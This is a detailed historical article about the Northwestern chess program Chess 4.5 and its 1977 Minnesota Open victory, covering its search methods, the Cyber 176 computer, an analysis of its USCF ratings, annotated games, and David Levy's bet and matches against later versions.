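# The Chess Program That Won the 1977 Minnesota Open

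## The program, its computer and the rating scale

On 20 February 1977 a computer program called Chess 4.5 won the Minnesota Open, a chess tournament whose other entrants were all human. In *A Computer Chess Tutorial*, Whaland ranked the result far above anything an earlier program had done.

David Slate and Larry Atkin wrote Chess 4.5 at Northwestern University, near Chicago. The work began in 1968, when Atkin and another undergraduate, Keith Gorlen, wrote a chess program. Slate, a graduate student in physics and a good tournament player, heard about it and wrote his own. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who tells this story for ChessBase, says the two efforts merged in 1969. Gorlen left the university a year later, and Slate and Atkin carried on.

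Their program soon dominated the yearly contests between chess programs. In *Chess 4.5*, a chapter first published in 1977, Slate and Atkin (1988) count five victories in the United States computer championship between 1970 and 1975, with a second place in 1974. Those victories were weak evidence of its strength against people, since most of the other programs played badly.

Chess 4.5 won the Minnesota Open in February 1977, though some later accounts name Chess 4.6. Whaland and Carnegie-Mellon University's *Chess match* (1977), a press release from the month after the tournament, both name 4.5. The Northwestern professor Peter Frey writes in *CHESS 4.5* that Slate and Atkin revised the program during the spring and summer of 1977, and that the new name came with those revisions.

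### The rewrite of 1973

A chess position typically has 30 to 40 legal moves, and each allows about as many replies. Looking four ply ahead (a ply is one move by one side) leads to more than a million positions. The Northwestern programs up to Chess 3.6 reduced this number with selective search, examining only the moves that looked promising at each step.

By 1973 Slate and Atkin were so dissatisfied with Chess 3.6 that they chose to start again instead of repairing it. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes their account of its faults. They were also short of good programming tools. In a passage Schaeffer quotes, they complained that a job could wait for years when the right tool would have let them finish it in a day.

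The new program, Chess 4.0, used full-width search, which considers every legal move at each step down to a set depth. A selective program must choose which moves to examine before it has seen where they lead, and good chess moves often look terrible at first. If it discards a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate, further calculation won't recover the move. A full-width program can't make that mistake within its set depth, but it needs a fast computer because it spends most of its time on moves that no sensible player would consider. Wall (2020), in *CHESS x.x Chess Program*, links the switch to full-width search with the growing speed and capacity of computers.

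### How Chess 4.5 chose a move

At the start of a game, the program looked up the position in a stored library of openings instead of searching. The library held 5,000 positions in Chess 4.0, by Wall's count. In one of the program's Minnesota games, the first six moves came from the library.

Marsland's *Searching for Chess* divides any chess program into move generation, search and evaluation. Chess 4.5 listed all the legal moves in the position, then all the replies to each, and so on down to a fixed depth. An evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number, then scored the positions at that depth. Such a formula mostly counts pieces, then adds or subtracts smaller amounts for things like the safety of the king. The program carried the scores back up the tree of moves, assuming that each side always picks its best move.

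If a search stops at a fixed depth just after a queen takes a pawn, the formula counts an extra pawn, even though the opponent may be about to take the queen. Chess programs deal with this through a quiescence search, which follows captures and some checks beyond the set depth until the position settles. Frey lists additional checking moves in the quiescence search among the changes that produced Chess 4.6, so Chess 4.5 already had such a search.

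Even a fast computer doesn't have time to score every position in the tree. It doesn't need to, because a method called alpha-beta discards lines that cannot affect the choice of move. For example, in a two-ply search, the program might have three possible moves and the opponent three replies to each. Scores are in pawns, and higher is better for the program.

| Program's move | Scores after the opponent's replies | Value of the move |
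|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +1, +2 | +1 |
| B | −2, (skipped), (skipped) | −2 or lower |
| C | +4, +2, +3 | +2 |

The opponent will answer A with the reply that leaves the program only +1, so A is worth +1. The first reply to B leads to −2. B is now worse than A and the other two replies cannot improve it, so the program can drop B without scoring them. It has to score all three replies to C, because each is above +1, and C turns out to be the best move at +2. The program has scored seven of the nine positions and is still guaranteed to choose the same move as a complete search, which is not true of selective search.

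The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had looked at C first, it could have dropped A after the second reply (+1 is below +2) and B after the first, scoring six positions in total. If it had also looked at the opponent's best replies first, it would have scored only five. In general, if every position has *b* moves and the search goes *d* ply deep, a complete search scores *b*^*d* end positions. Alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores about 2*b*^(*d*/2) when *d* is even. For 35 moves and six ply, that cuts the number from 1.8 billion to about 86,000.

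Nobody knows the best move order in advance, since the search is meant to find the best move, so the program uses iterative deepening. It searches one ply deep, then starts over and searches two ply, then three, each time beginning with the move that came out best in the previous round. Repeating the early rounds adds little work. If each additional ply multiplies the work by six, which is roughly what good ordering gives, all the earlier rounds together take about a fifth as much work as the last one. The program also has a reasonable move ready whenever its time runs out.

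Monroe Newborn, who helped organise the first computer championship, credited Frey with the idea of using iterative deepening. In remarks that Schaeffer quotes, Newborn said the technique lifted programs from weak Class A play to almost master level in a year or two. Some of that improvement probably came from faster computers, which the programs moved to in the same period.

The search also reaches many positions more than once. For example, White can advance a pawn and then develop a knight, or do the two in the opposite order, and reach the same position if Black's moves are the same. Chess 4.5 stored the positions it had examined, with their scores, in a transposition table. When a position came up again, the program could reuse the score if the earlier search had gone deep enough. If it hadn't, the best move from that search was still a good one to try first, so the table and iterative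 deepening helped each other. The Chessprogramming wiki also lists the killer heuristic among the program's methods. Under this rule of thumb, a program that finds a move refuting one line tries it early in neighbouring lines, because the same threat often works there too.

In its press release, Carnegie-Mellon attributed the program's success to careful refinement and a tremendously fast computer, and described the essential methods as years old. It also said it had pioneered many of those methods in the late 1950s, so it was hardly a neutral judge of how much was new. Schaeffer gives Slate and Atkin more credit for original ideas, and also credits their careful programming.

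### The Cyber 176

In its early years the program ran on Northwestern's own computer, a CDC 6400 from the Minneapolis manufacturer Control Data. Then it began to run on bigger, borrowed machines from the same company. Newborn describes a 1975 exhibition in which it played two games at once, one on the 6400 and the other on a newer Cyber. The Chessprogramming wiki's *David Slate* names David Cahlander, a consultant at Control Data, as a supporter of the project, and he arranged time on the Cyber 176 for a later match.

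The Cyber 176 was a mainframe at Control Data's headquarters in Minneapolis. Ars Electronica (1980) gives its speed as about 18 million instructions a second. Slate and Atkin wrote the program for this family of machines in assembly language, which specifies each processor instruction and wastes very little processor time. The Computer History Museum's *Chess 4.6 source code* preserves the program in that form.

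Figures for the number of positions it examined vary a good deal, partly because they belong to different versions:

- For Chess 4.5 in October 1976, Wall gives 1,500 positions a second and also 800,000 positions a move. The two do not fit together. At 1,500 a second, 800,000 positions would take almost nine minutes, and Frey puts the program's usual time in tournaments at about 80 seconds a move.
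- For Chess 4.7 in December 1978, an appendix by Slate and Frey gives an average of 3,600 a second. This is the figure to trust most, since Slate wrote the program.
- For Chess 4.9, Ars Electronica gives more than 700,000 positions in 180 seconds, or about 3,900 a second. That works out at some 4,600 machine instructions for each position.

The program's speed in Minnesota was probably between about 1,500 and 3,600 positions a second. Frey printed its computing times for one of the games there, which range from 1 to 345 seconds a move. The average was 96 seconds, but this seems to count the six library moves as taking no time. The 26 moves that the program calculated took about 117 seconds on average, enough for about 175,000 positions at the lower speed and 420,000 at the higher one.

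Without alpha-beta, neither number of positions would be enough to search four ply from a position with 35 legal moves. With alpha-beta and perfect move ordering, both would be enough for six ply, and seven would need about 1.5 million. Move ordering is never perfect in practice, and the quiescence search also uses up positions, so five or six ply, or about three moves by each side, is a fair estimate of how deep the machine could search.

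Chess 4.5 calculated only during its own turn. Frey lists the ability to calculate during the opponent's turn as one of the improvements in Chess 4.6.

### What the ratings mean

The United States Chess Federation (USCF) gives each tournament player a number that estimates playing strength from results against other rated players. It divides the scale into bands, with Class C starting at 1400, Class B at 1600, Class A at 1800, Expert at 2000 and Master at 2200. Schaeffer puts the best programs of 1970 at roughly 1400. Slate was an Expert, rated 2050. Carnegie-Mellon's press release listed Bobby Fischer, the former world champion, at 2800.

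An Expert at the bottom of the band is 200 points short of Master. Under the rules in the United States Chess Federation's *1977 yearbook* (1977), an established player gains 16 points for a win and loses 16 for a defeat, with an adjustment of 4 per cent of the difference between the two ratings. When a Master rated 2200 plays an Expert rated 2000, this adjustment takes 8 points from the Master's rating in every game, so the Master has to score three points out of every four to break even. To become a Master, a player must also reach the required rating in tournament play against Experts or Masters, so nobody can qualify by repeatedly beating weaker players.

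Newcomers fall under a simpler rule. For a player's first 24 games the federation uses the performance rating, which is the rating that the results would imply if nothing else were known about the player:

performance rating = average opponent rating + 400 × (wins − losses) / games

The yearbook gives the example of a player who beats an opponent rated 1350, draws with one rated 1600 and loses to three rated 1700, 1400 and 1450. The opponents' average rating is 1500. One win minus three losses is −2, and 400 × (−2) / 5 is −160, so the player's performance rating is 1500 − 160 = 1340.

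The formula works tolerably well for mixed results but poorly for perfect ones. When a player wins every game, the fraction is always 1 and the formula gives the opponents' average plus 400. Five wins against opponents who average 1700 therefore give 2100, whether the player is Fischer or someone whose real strength is 1900 and who had a good weekend. A player of 1900 should score about 75 per cent against opponents of 1700, so if no games end in draws, the chance of five straight wins is 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24 per cent.

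A player who wins every game gets a performance rating 400 points above the opponents' average rating, whether the player wins one game or twenty. An additional win can even lower the performance rating. A player who beats an opponent rated 1900 has a performance rating of 2300, but if the same player then beats someone rated 1400, it drops to 2050. The formula can measure a player's strength only after a loss or a draw, so the federation averages a new player's games from all events together. Chess 4.5 still counted as a new player, with 16 tournament games against people by late March 1977.

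## The tournament results and the rating they supported

Chess 4.5 played its first tournament against people seven months before the Minnesota Open, at the Paul Masson American Chess Championships in Saratoga, California, on 24 and 25 July 1976. It entered the Class B section and won all five games. Frey gives the opponents' ratings as between 1693 and 1784 and prints three of the games, none of which went past move 31. Wall (2020) reports in *Computer Chess Timeline* that the programmers turned down the program's $700 prize.

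The result surprised Slate and Atkin as much as anyone, because they had always put their program at about Class C. One opponent called it the "strongest 1572 player that he had ever seen". In a 1978 appendix, Frey says they had estimated its strength in early 1976 at about 1800. The Class C estimate fits their surprise better, because an 1800 player ought to do well in a Class B section. Slate (2020) still called the result impressive.

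The program's rating before the tournament was 1572 according to that opponent and 1579 according to Wall. Either figure was out of date. The federation's list for December 1974 gives 1579 as the rating of Chess 4.0, from 14 games. A player whose real strength was 1579 would win about 28 per cent of games against opponents rated around 1740, and five in a row about once in 500 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation for the result.

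It is harder to say how much stronger than 1579 the program was. Wall gives its performance rating as 2184 in the timeline but 1950 in the shorter history of the program. Neither number follows from the federation's formula. Frey prints the ratings of three of the five opponents, 1693, 1742 and 1784, and the other two were within that range, so the average was between 1721 and 1757. Five wins add 400 points to the average, which gives a performance rating of 2121 to 2157. The figure of 2184 is exactly 400 more than 1784, so somebody probably used the strongest opponent's rating instead of the average.

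After the tournament the official rating rose only to 1722. That looks like a small reward for a perfect score, but it is what the federation's rule for new players gives if Chess 4.0 and Chess 4.5 count as one player. The older program had 14 games at 1579 and the newer one had five at about 2122:

(14 × 1579 + 5 × 2122) / 19 = 1722

The figures agree closely enough to suggest that the federation calculated the rating this way. If so, the weak results from 1974 and earlier were still lowering the rating after the program had become much stronger.

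### The Minnesota Open and the state championship

The 84th Minnesota Open ended on 20 February 1977. Carnegie-Mellon University described the field as Class A and Expert players, so the opposition was one or two rating bands stronger than in California. In the first round the program beat Warren Stenberg, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota rated 1969. In the second, on 19 February, it beat Charles Fenner, an Expert rated 2016. It then lost to Walter Morris, rated 2175, 25 points short of Master. Wall gives its final score as five wins and one loss.

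First place qualified the program for the Minnesota State Championship. The board of the state chess association called an emergency meeting to decide whether to accept a computer, and voted to let it play. The program finished last, with one win, one draw and three losses. Wall takes this account from a June 1977 *Chess Life* article by David Levy, a Scottish International Master. By August of that year, the national federation had voted to allow computers into human tournaments but had not decided whether they could win prize money, according to Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977).

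The same article credits the Minnesota win to Chess 4.6 and dates it to 1976, which conflicts with Carnegie-Mellon's press release and the game records in Frey's appendix. Those records list Chess 4.5 for the game against Fenner and for a game against Levy on 1 April. They list Chess 4.6 only for the August games at the world computer championship in Toronto. Sports Illustrated was reporting on that championship and probably used the program's current name for its earlier results.

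The version that won in Minnesota was probably a little weaker than the one that became world computer champion, because Slate and Atkin revised the program to prepare for Toronto. Besides changing the search, they gave king safety more weight in the evaluation function and made the transposition table more efficient.

### Did the program lose a game in Minnesota?

Indirect evidence suggests that the program won five games and lost one in Minnesota, though some later accounts give five wins and no losses. Neither Wall nor Frey prints a crosstable (the grid of a tournament's results), which would settle the question.

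First, the report of the loss names Morris and gives his rating. Someone retelling the story of a victory could easily leave out a defeat, but would be unlikely to invent one against a named opponent.

The number of games also fits. Carnegie-Mellon wrote on 27 March 1977 that Chess 4.5 had recently played 16 games in three tournaments and had won two of the three. It played five games in the Paul Masson tournament and five in the state championship, which leaves six for the Minnesota Open. Five wins and no losses would bring the total to only 15, unless there was also a draw that nobody mentions. Replacing the state championship with a six-game tournament at Northwestern in January 1974 would also bring the total to 16, but Chess 4.0 played in that one, three years earlier, so it was hardly a recent result for Chess 4.5.

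The performance rating gives another check. Wall reports 2271 for the Minnesota Open, and the formula shows how strong the opposition must have been under each score:

| Score | Points the formula adds | Average opponent | Average of the three unnamed opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five wins, one loss | 267 | 2004 | 1955 |
| Five wins, no losses | 400 | 1871 | 1790 |

The last column excludes Stenberg and Fenner, and its first row also excludes Morris. With one loss, the three unnamed opponents average 1955, which is high in Class A and matches Frey's description of the field as experts and high Class A players. With no losses, they average 1790, which is Class B. Most American opens pair players with similar scores, so a program that kept winning should have met stronger opponents in the later rounds.

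The score and the performance rating both come from Wall, so this check shows only that the two figures agree with each other. They could share an error, and the 2184 for the Paul Masson tournament is a reason for caution.

The perfect score may come from a different tournament. On 30 April 1978 the program won the Twin Cities Open in Minneapolis, winning all five of its games. Frey and the Chessprogramming wiki both name the version as Chess 4.6, although Wall's timeline has Chess 4.7. An account that gives Chess 4.6 five wins and no losses at an open tournament in Minnesota therefore correctly describes the 1978 event. Some accounts with the perfect score also say that the Minnesota win led the United States champion, Walter Browne, to invite the program to an exhibition. That exhibition took place on 6 May 1978, six days after the Twin Cities Open and more than a year after the Minnesota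 Open.

A mix-up between the two events is likely, but it cannot explain every mistake, because Sports Illustrated named the wrong version eight months before the Twin Cities Open took place.

### Two different numbers: 2271 and 2070

The 2271 was a performance rating for a single tournament, so it did not make the program a Master, even though the Master band starts at 2200. A month later, Carnegie-Mellon gave the program a rating of 2070, in the Expert band, based on all 16 games.

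The press release does not show how the 2070 rating was calculated, but a plain average over the 16 games is plausible. The program's performance rating was between 2121 and 2157 over five games at the Paul Masson tournament, and 2271 over six games at the Minnesota Open. For all 16 games to average 2070, its performance rating in the state championship must have been between about 1740 and 1780. With one win, one draw and three losses, that rating would be 160 points below its opponents' average, so those opponents would have averaged between about 1900 and 1940. That is rather low for a state championship, but believable.

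Without the state championship, in which the program finished last, its other 11 games average between 2203 and 2219, just inside the Master band. An account that mentions only the two tournament victories therefore makes the program look like a Master, when its full record was that of an Expert.

The federation's own year-end lists were less generous. Wall gives these figures from the lists, with the press release and the Twin Cities Open added for comparison:

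| Date | Version | Rating | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1974 | Chess 4.0 | 1579 | Class C |
| December 1976 | Chess 4.5 | 1722 | Class B |
| March 1977 (press release) | Chess 4.5 | 2070 | Expert |
| December 1977 | Chess 4.6 | 1935 | Class A |
| April 1978, after the Twin Cities Open | Chess 4.6 | 2040 | Expert |
| December 1978 | Chess 4.6 | 2040 | Expert |

The older games probably explain most of the difference between 2070 and 1935. If the federation kept one record for the whole series of programs, Chess 4.5 entered the Minnesota Open with 19 games at 1722. Adding six games at 2271 gives an average of about 1854. The program would also have passed the 24-game limit for new players during the tournament, although Carnegie-Mellon's count of 16 games would leave it below the limit in March. The 1854 average is about 80 points below the year-end figure, even before the poor result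 in the state championship is included, so the program must have gained points elsewhere or the federation must have made some further adjustment.

In September 1977 Chess 4.6 entered the top section of the Aaronson tournament in London. It lost its first game, won the next two and drew the last three. Wall says that one of the draws, against a Swiss player named Joppen, was the first by a computer against a master in tournament play. Wall's shorter history says the program achieved a rating of 2000 there, which is again an Expert's result. This version had several improvements over the one that played in Minnesota.

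### The Twin Cities Open

The program's rating rose from 1936 to 2040 at the Twin Cities Open. This was the first time its official rating, as opposed to the figure in the press release, had reached the Expert band.

A rise of 104 points is more than five wins would normally bring. Under the federation's rule for established players, five wins earn 80 points, plus 4 per cent of the difference in ratings for each game. To gain the other 24 points, the program would have needed opponents with an average rating of 2056. One of the five was Bill Elger, whose rating was 1668, so the other four would have had to average about 2150. Either the program met some very strong players or the federation used more than the basic rule. Wall gives a different rating, 2070, in the entry for the exhibition six days later, but that figure may repeat the previous year's press release.

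Later versions were not much stronger. Wall gives Chess 4.9, the last of the series, a rating of about 2100 in 1979. If Chess 4.5 had already been a Master in February 1977, the program would have become weaker despite two years of improvements.

### How much sixteen games can show

In the performance formula, turning one win into a loss lowers the result by 800 divided by the number of games. Over six games, that is 133 points, so if Chess 4.5 had lost one of the games it won in Minnesota, its performance would have been 2138 instead of 2271, which is below Master level. Over 16 games, the difference is 50 points, so two more losses in place of wins would have reduced the 2070 to 1970, which is Class A.

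The 2070 rating has a margin of error of roughly 180 points either way. The program scored 11.5 points out of 16, or 72 per cent. For a player who scores at that rate, the result of a single game typically differs from the expected score by about 0.45 of a point. Averaging over 16 games divides this by four, the square root of 16, which leaves 0.11. The formula multiplies differences in the average score by 800, so the typical error is about 90 rating points. Allowing twice that on either side, as is usual for 95 per cent confidence, gives a range from 1890 to 2250.

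That range includes every Expert, good Class A players, and weak Masters. It excludes Class C, where Slate and Atkin had placed their program before the Paul Masson tournament, and Class B, where the federation still rated it in December 1976.

The Minnesota Open alone is weaker evidence of the program's strength, partly because it was the best of the three tournaments. Assuming no draws, a player whose real strength is 2000 would win at least five of six games against opponents averaging 2004 about one time in ten. The chance is about 29 per cent for a player of 2100 and about 55 per cent for a Master of 2200. An Expert who enters three tournaments has a fair chance of doing that well in one of them.

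## The games and the reaction of chess players

Frey printed the moves of one game from the Minnesota Open, the program's second-round win over Charles Fenner on 19 February 1977.

### The game against Fenner

Modern chess notation names each square by a letter from a to h, running left to right from White's side, and a number from 1 to 8, counting away from White. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, and a move without a capital letter is a pawn move. An x marks a capture, + marks a check, and O-O and O-O-O mark kingside and queenside castling. Chess 4.5 played White.

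1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 e6 3.d4 cxd4 4.Nxd4 a6 5.c4 Nf6 6.Bd3 Qc7 7.O-O Bc5 8.Nb3 Ba7 9.Nc3 Nc6 10.Bg5 Ne5 11.Bxf6 gxf6 12.Qe2 d6 13.Kh1 Bd7 14.f4 Nxd3 15.Qxd3 O-O-O 16.Rad1 Bc6 17.f5 Bb8 18.g3 h5 19.fxe6 h4 20.Rxf6 hxg3 21.Qxg3 Rdg8 22.exf7 Qxf7 23.Rxf7 Rxg3 24.Nd5 Be8 25.Nb6+ Kd8 26.Rxb7 Bc6 27.Rxb8+ Kc7 28.Rc8+ Rxc8 29.hxg3 Bxe4+ 30.Kg1 Rh8 31.Nd5+ Kc6 32.Na5+ and Black resigned.

Fenner attacked on the white king's side of the board. The program went on taking pawns, and between moves 19 and 22 it won four and lost two. After the queens were traded, Black had a rook on g3 that White's h-pawn could not legally capture. The pawn was pinned, because leaving the h-file would have exposed the king on h1 to Black's other rook, on h8.

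Fenner offered a draw after 24.Nd5, when he was two pawns behind. Frey notes only that Chess 4.5 declined, so the decision may have been its operators'. It was the right one on material, but the position was still dangerous for White. This was the board after Black's 27th move, with White's pieces in capitals:

```
8  . R . . . . . r
7  . . k . . . . .
6  p N b p . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . P . P . . .
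3  . N . . . . r .
2  P P . . . . . P
1  . . . R . . . K
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black threatens checkmate by taking the pawn on e4 with the bishop. White's king would have no escape, because Black's rook on g3 covers g1 and g2 and White's own pawn blocks h2. The natural capture 28.Rxh8 wins a rook but allows 28...Bxe4 mate.

The program played 28.Rc8+ instead, offering its rook. Black's rook left the h-file to take it, so White's h-pawn was no longer pinned and could capture Black's other rook on g3. That capture also freed the g1 square for White's king, so 29...Bxe4+ was check but not mate. Fenner could have answered 28.Rc8+ by taking the knight on b6 with his king. Then 29.Rxh8 would still allow the mate, but 29.Rxd6 pins the bishop against the king and keeps a winning advantage for White.

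Black has two legal moves in the final position. After 32...Kc5, 33.b4 is checkmate, and after 32...Kd7, 33.Nf6+ attacks the king and bishop and wins the bishop. According to Frey's record, the program spent 266 seconds on its 26th move and one second on 28.Rc8+, so it had probably found the idea earlier.

Frey called this "one of the best games ever played by a computer". He was a colleague of the programmers and was comparing the game only with those of other computers, but the last nine moves support his judgment. Those moves also suited the program, because almost every one was a capture, a check or a direct threat, and White never needed to see more than a few moves ahead. The game is therefore good evidence that the program calculated accurately, but little evidence of how well it could plan.

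### The bet with David Levy

The Minnesota result revived a bet that began at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968 (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). David Levy, then the Scottish champion, had just beaten John McCarthy, a Stanford professor of artificial intelligence, in a friendly game. McCarthy said that within ten years a program could beat Levy. Levy offered to bet £500 that none would, and their host, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, took on half of McCarthy's stake.

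In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy says he earned £895 a year at the time. Seymour Papert of MIT and Ed Kozdrowicki, who co-wrote a rival chess program, later joined for £250 each. Michie doubled his share in about 1974, which brought the total to £1,250.

Michie was visiting Carnegie-Mellon when Chess 4.5 won in Minnesota, and he invited Levy to Pittsburgh to play it. Levy had seen no point in a formal match before then because no program was good enough. The tournament victory persuaded him to put his money at risk. He joked that it was time to defend the human race "when CHESS 4.5 began doing well", in a passage quoted in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

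The terms favoured Levy. According to Carnegie-Mellon University, he could have a rematch if he lost or drew, but the computer could not have one during that visit if he won. Hans Berliner, an International Master at the university and a former world correspondence chess champion, put the computer's chances at one in ten.

The players' ratings give a similar estimate. The university listed Levy at 2375 and the program at 2070, and with that gap the weaker player would be expected to score about 15 per cent. Levy later said that his rating of 2360 to 2370 was on the international scale and was equivalent to about 2510 on the American scale. With that figure, the program would be expected to score about 7 per cent.

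Levy played the program on 1 April 1977 and won in 43 moves with the black pieces. He avoided early complications and moved his knight back and forth while the program advanced its pawns. On moves 27 and 28, an exchange of pawns left him with a passed pawn on a5, one that no enemy pawn could block or capture on its way to becoming a queen. It reached a1 on move 41, and the program had to give up a rook for it. The pawn became a queen about 26 ply after the exchange, but the program could search perhaps five or six ply ahead, so its search did not detect the danger until very late.

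Frey concluded that Levy had exploited the program's "inability to make long-range plans", and that Levy's experience with computers was an important asset. Creative Computing (1977) reported that Levy had used the same method in a 1975 exhibition against several programs, when he tried to leave their stored openings quickly and to keep the positions closed, with pawns blocking the pieces' lines of attack. The game at Carnegie-Mellon was therefore a harder test for the program than a tournament game against an equally strong player without that experience. As far as the record shows, Fenner had no such experience, and he opened lines towards the white king.

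### What players said in 1977

Berliner had described the same weakness before the match. After studying the program's games, he judged its tactics superb, "of Grandmaster quality", but its strategy and long-term planning only mediocre. In chess, tactics are short sequences of forcing moves, and strategy is the gradual improvement of a position when nothing forcing is available. His verdict fits both games, and it also explains how a program could win a tournament without playing well all round, since players below master level make many tactical mistakes.

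None of the program's Minnesota opponents is known to have commented on the tournament itself. Warren Stenberg, apparently the same man who lost to the program in the first round, did comment on one of its later games. While watching the world computer championship in Toronto in August 1977, he said, "The pawn structure looks like a horde of Brazilian army ants."

Sports Illustrated collected other opinions at Toronto:

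- Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion who was writing a chess program himself, stressed that people tire and change slowly, while a computer has speed and a great memory.
- Edward Lasker, a 92-year-old master, disagreed. "Some thoughts you can't program," he said.
- Shelby Lyman, who had commented on the 1972 world championship for television, recalled watching a computer lose an endgame that year and calling it stupid. By 1977 he was impressed.
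- Monroe Newborn said that the best players had come to laugh seven years earlier and now came to watch.
- Levy, with a year of his bet left to run, said he would need odds the next time.

Botvinnik and Newborn both had a professional interest in computer chess, and by then so did Levy. Lyman's change of mind is more telling because he had been contemptuous at first. None of them claimed that the program already played like a master, and according to the magazine, the best programs were no match for a master.

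The national federation voted that summer to admit computers, a practical response to the same results. Under the detailed rules in place by the start of 1979, a program could not join the federation, but its programmer could register it for $15 a year, normally a month before its first rated tournament. Programmers also had to give a month's notice of significant changes to the program or the computer. This protected the ratings of human opponents, who might otherwise face a much stronger machine under an old rating. An operator could resign or accept a draw for the program if the arbiter agreed beforehand.

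### Blitz games and the Browne exhibition

Chess 4.5 had already beaten strong players at blitz, where the human had five minutes for the whole game and the machine about five seconds a move. Frey prints two such wins from Houston in October 1976, against players rated 2039 and 2131, both higher than Fenner's rating.

On 18 September 1977 in London, the revised Chess 4.6 beat Michael Stean, a grandmaster rated 2485, at the same speed. Stean lost a pawn in the opening and complained about "the damned computer". He called the program a genius after its 27th move, said "Help" after its 28th, and resigned after its 39th. He had sacrificed material to attack the white king, but the attack failed.

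A blitz win over a grandmaster is weaker evidence of a program's strength than it seems, because with a few seconds a move even a grandmaster can't check every capture, while a full-width search to a modest depth checks them all. Frey thought that such programs might be better at blitz, relative to people, than at tournament chess. The program's own results support this. Byte (1978) gives the next version, Chess 4.7, a blitz performance rating of 2450 and a rating of 2030 from 31 tournament games. The 420-point difference measures how much the short time limit hurt its opponents. Blitz also gave them almost no time to prepare the kind of slow plan that beat the program in Pittsburgh.

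The machine had a different kind of time advantage at Walter Browne's exhibition in May 1978, where the champion walked from board to board to play 44 opponents at once. He said beforehand that he fully expected to beat the computer, but Chess 4.6 won in 64 moves.

According to Frey's record, the program computed for a little over four hours in total, or more than four minutes for each move it calculated. Browne spent 26 minutes at its board. He also chose a sharp opening, as masters often do in exhibitions to beat weak opponents quickly. This gave the program the kind of position it handled best.

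Apart from the win over Browne, the game offers evidence about how well a computer can play the endgame. Levy and others had said that computers were especially weak in this phase, when few pieces remain and plans tend to be long. Frey answered that the last 15 or so moves were anything but weak, though he allowed that this game might be an exception. An exhibition can show that a program can play a sound game from start to finish, but not that it would beat the same master on equal terms.

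### The match of 1978

Both sides had normal tournament time in Levy's final defence of the bet. He played Chess 4.7 at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto from 26 August to 4 September 1978, sitting in a glass booth in a dinner suit. The program still ran on the Cyber 176, connected by telephone. Byte's report, by one of the program's operators, quotes Levy as saying that after the program's tournament wins in California and Minnesota he expected "just a bit of work" instead of a formality.

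Levy won the match 3½–1½, not 4½–1½ as some later accounts say. The game records in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* add up to this score, and Levy confirmed in his oral history that the sixth game was never played, because he had already won.

| Game | Levy's approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow, but he misjudged a sacrifice | Draw |
| 2 | Slow | Levy won |
| 3 | Slow | Levy won |
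| 4 | Sharp gambit | Chess 4.7 won |
| 5 | Slow | Levy won |

Levy (1978) described his method as "doing nothing, but doing it very carefully", until the program damaged its own position. The method nearly failed in the first game, when the program gave up a knight for an attack that he had underestimated and reached an ending three pawns ahead. The program then planned too poorly to win, which matches Berliner's description of strong tactics and weak planning.

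Levy had 2½ points from three games and needed only another half-point, so he decided to fight the program at what it did best. He opened the fourth game with a risky gambit that a Toronto street player had been teaching for 50 cents a lesson. The program won in 56 moves, a result Byte called the first computer victory over a master in tournament play. On move 47 the masters watching believed it must lose material, but it played a bishop check that all of them had missed.

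Levy went back to waiting in the fifth game and won. The match was close to a controlled experiment, since the opponent, program and time limit stayed the same while Levy deliberately changed his style in one game. Five games is a very small sample, and his choice of an unsound opening partly explains his loss. Even so, the result supports the view that the program was much stronger in tactical positions than in slow ones.

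The five games against Levy are a poor basis for a rating. By the federation's formula, Levy's three wins, a draw and a loss put the program 160 points below him. If his American rating was about 2510, the program's would be 2350, well above the Master level and more than 300 points above its tournament rating. Had the program won one of the games it lost, the figure would be 160 points higher. Levy thought that he could have won 3½–½ by taking no risks, and he put the program at least 200 points below himself. He agreed when his interviewer, Newborn, suggested a rating of about 2000, perhaps more.

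A game in Hamburg on 7 February 1979 also shows the limit of the program's tactics. *Computer chess history* (Friedel, 2017) reprints notes on it by Levy and others. Levy again chose a wild opening, this time against Chess 4.8, and by move 17 he considered himself hopelessly lost. Ten moves later the program entered a sequence that lost its queen. It had searched as far as move 29, and beyond that only checks and captures, so it missed Levy's 30th move, a rook move that was neither. The game ended in a draw. The grandmaster Viktor Korchnoi also beat Chess 4.8 comfortably soon afterwards.

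In December 1978 a newspaper quoted Lasker as retracting his claim that computers could not play like a master, because he had lost games to Chess 4.7 himself. He was well over 90, so his defeats are weak evidence of master strength, but he was conceding that he had been wrong. Levy, who had beaten the program three times that summer, had also found it far more difficult than he had dreamed possible when he made the bet.

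## Computer speed and forecasts of a master-level machine

Early in 1976, chess programs were improving so slowly that a machine of master strength looked decades away. Wall says they had gained less than 200 points in the previous ten years, and that at this rate a computer would need another 60 years to challenge the world champion. At 20 points a year, 60 years would have added 1,200 points, taking the program from its old rating of 1579 to about Bobby Fischer's level. According to Sports Illustrated, the chess establishment held programs in contempt until the victories in California and Minnesota.

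Frey says that the version that played in 1976 was the one that had entered the 1975 computer championship, but on a more powerful Control Data machine. If the program was the same, the more powerful computer explained those victories, and further progress looked likely because computers would keep getting faster even without new ideas about chess. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, credits Chess 4.5 with first showing that raw hardware speed might work better than imitating human thought.

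### How much was due to the computer?

Frey's comparison lacks a baseline. Before July 1976, Chess 4.5 had played no human except David Levy, in the 1975 exhibition, so nobody knew how it would have scored in a tournament on the slower machine. The 1579 rating belonged to Chess 4.0, and two years of programming separated the two versions. Wall contradicts Frey about 1975, saying that year's version was Chess 4.4 and that the programmers added the transposition table in 1976. Frey was the programmers' colleague and is the more reliable source, but software could still explain part of the rise since 1974.

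The change of computer between 1975 and 1976 was also fairly modest. Wall lists 2.1 million arithmetic operations a second for the 1975 machine and 4.6 million for the Cyber 176, little more than double. The difference between the Cyber 176 and the program's regular computer at Northwestern was larger. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) says that the regular computer was ten times slower, and that the same program played more than a full rating class better on the Cyber 176.

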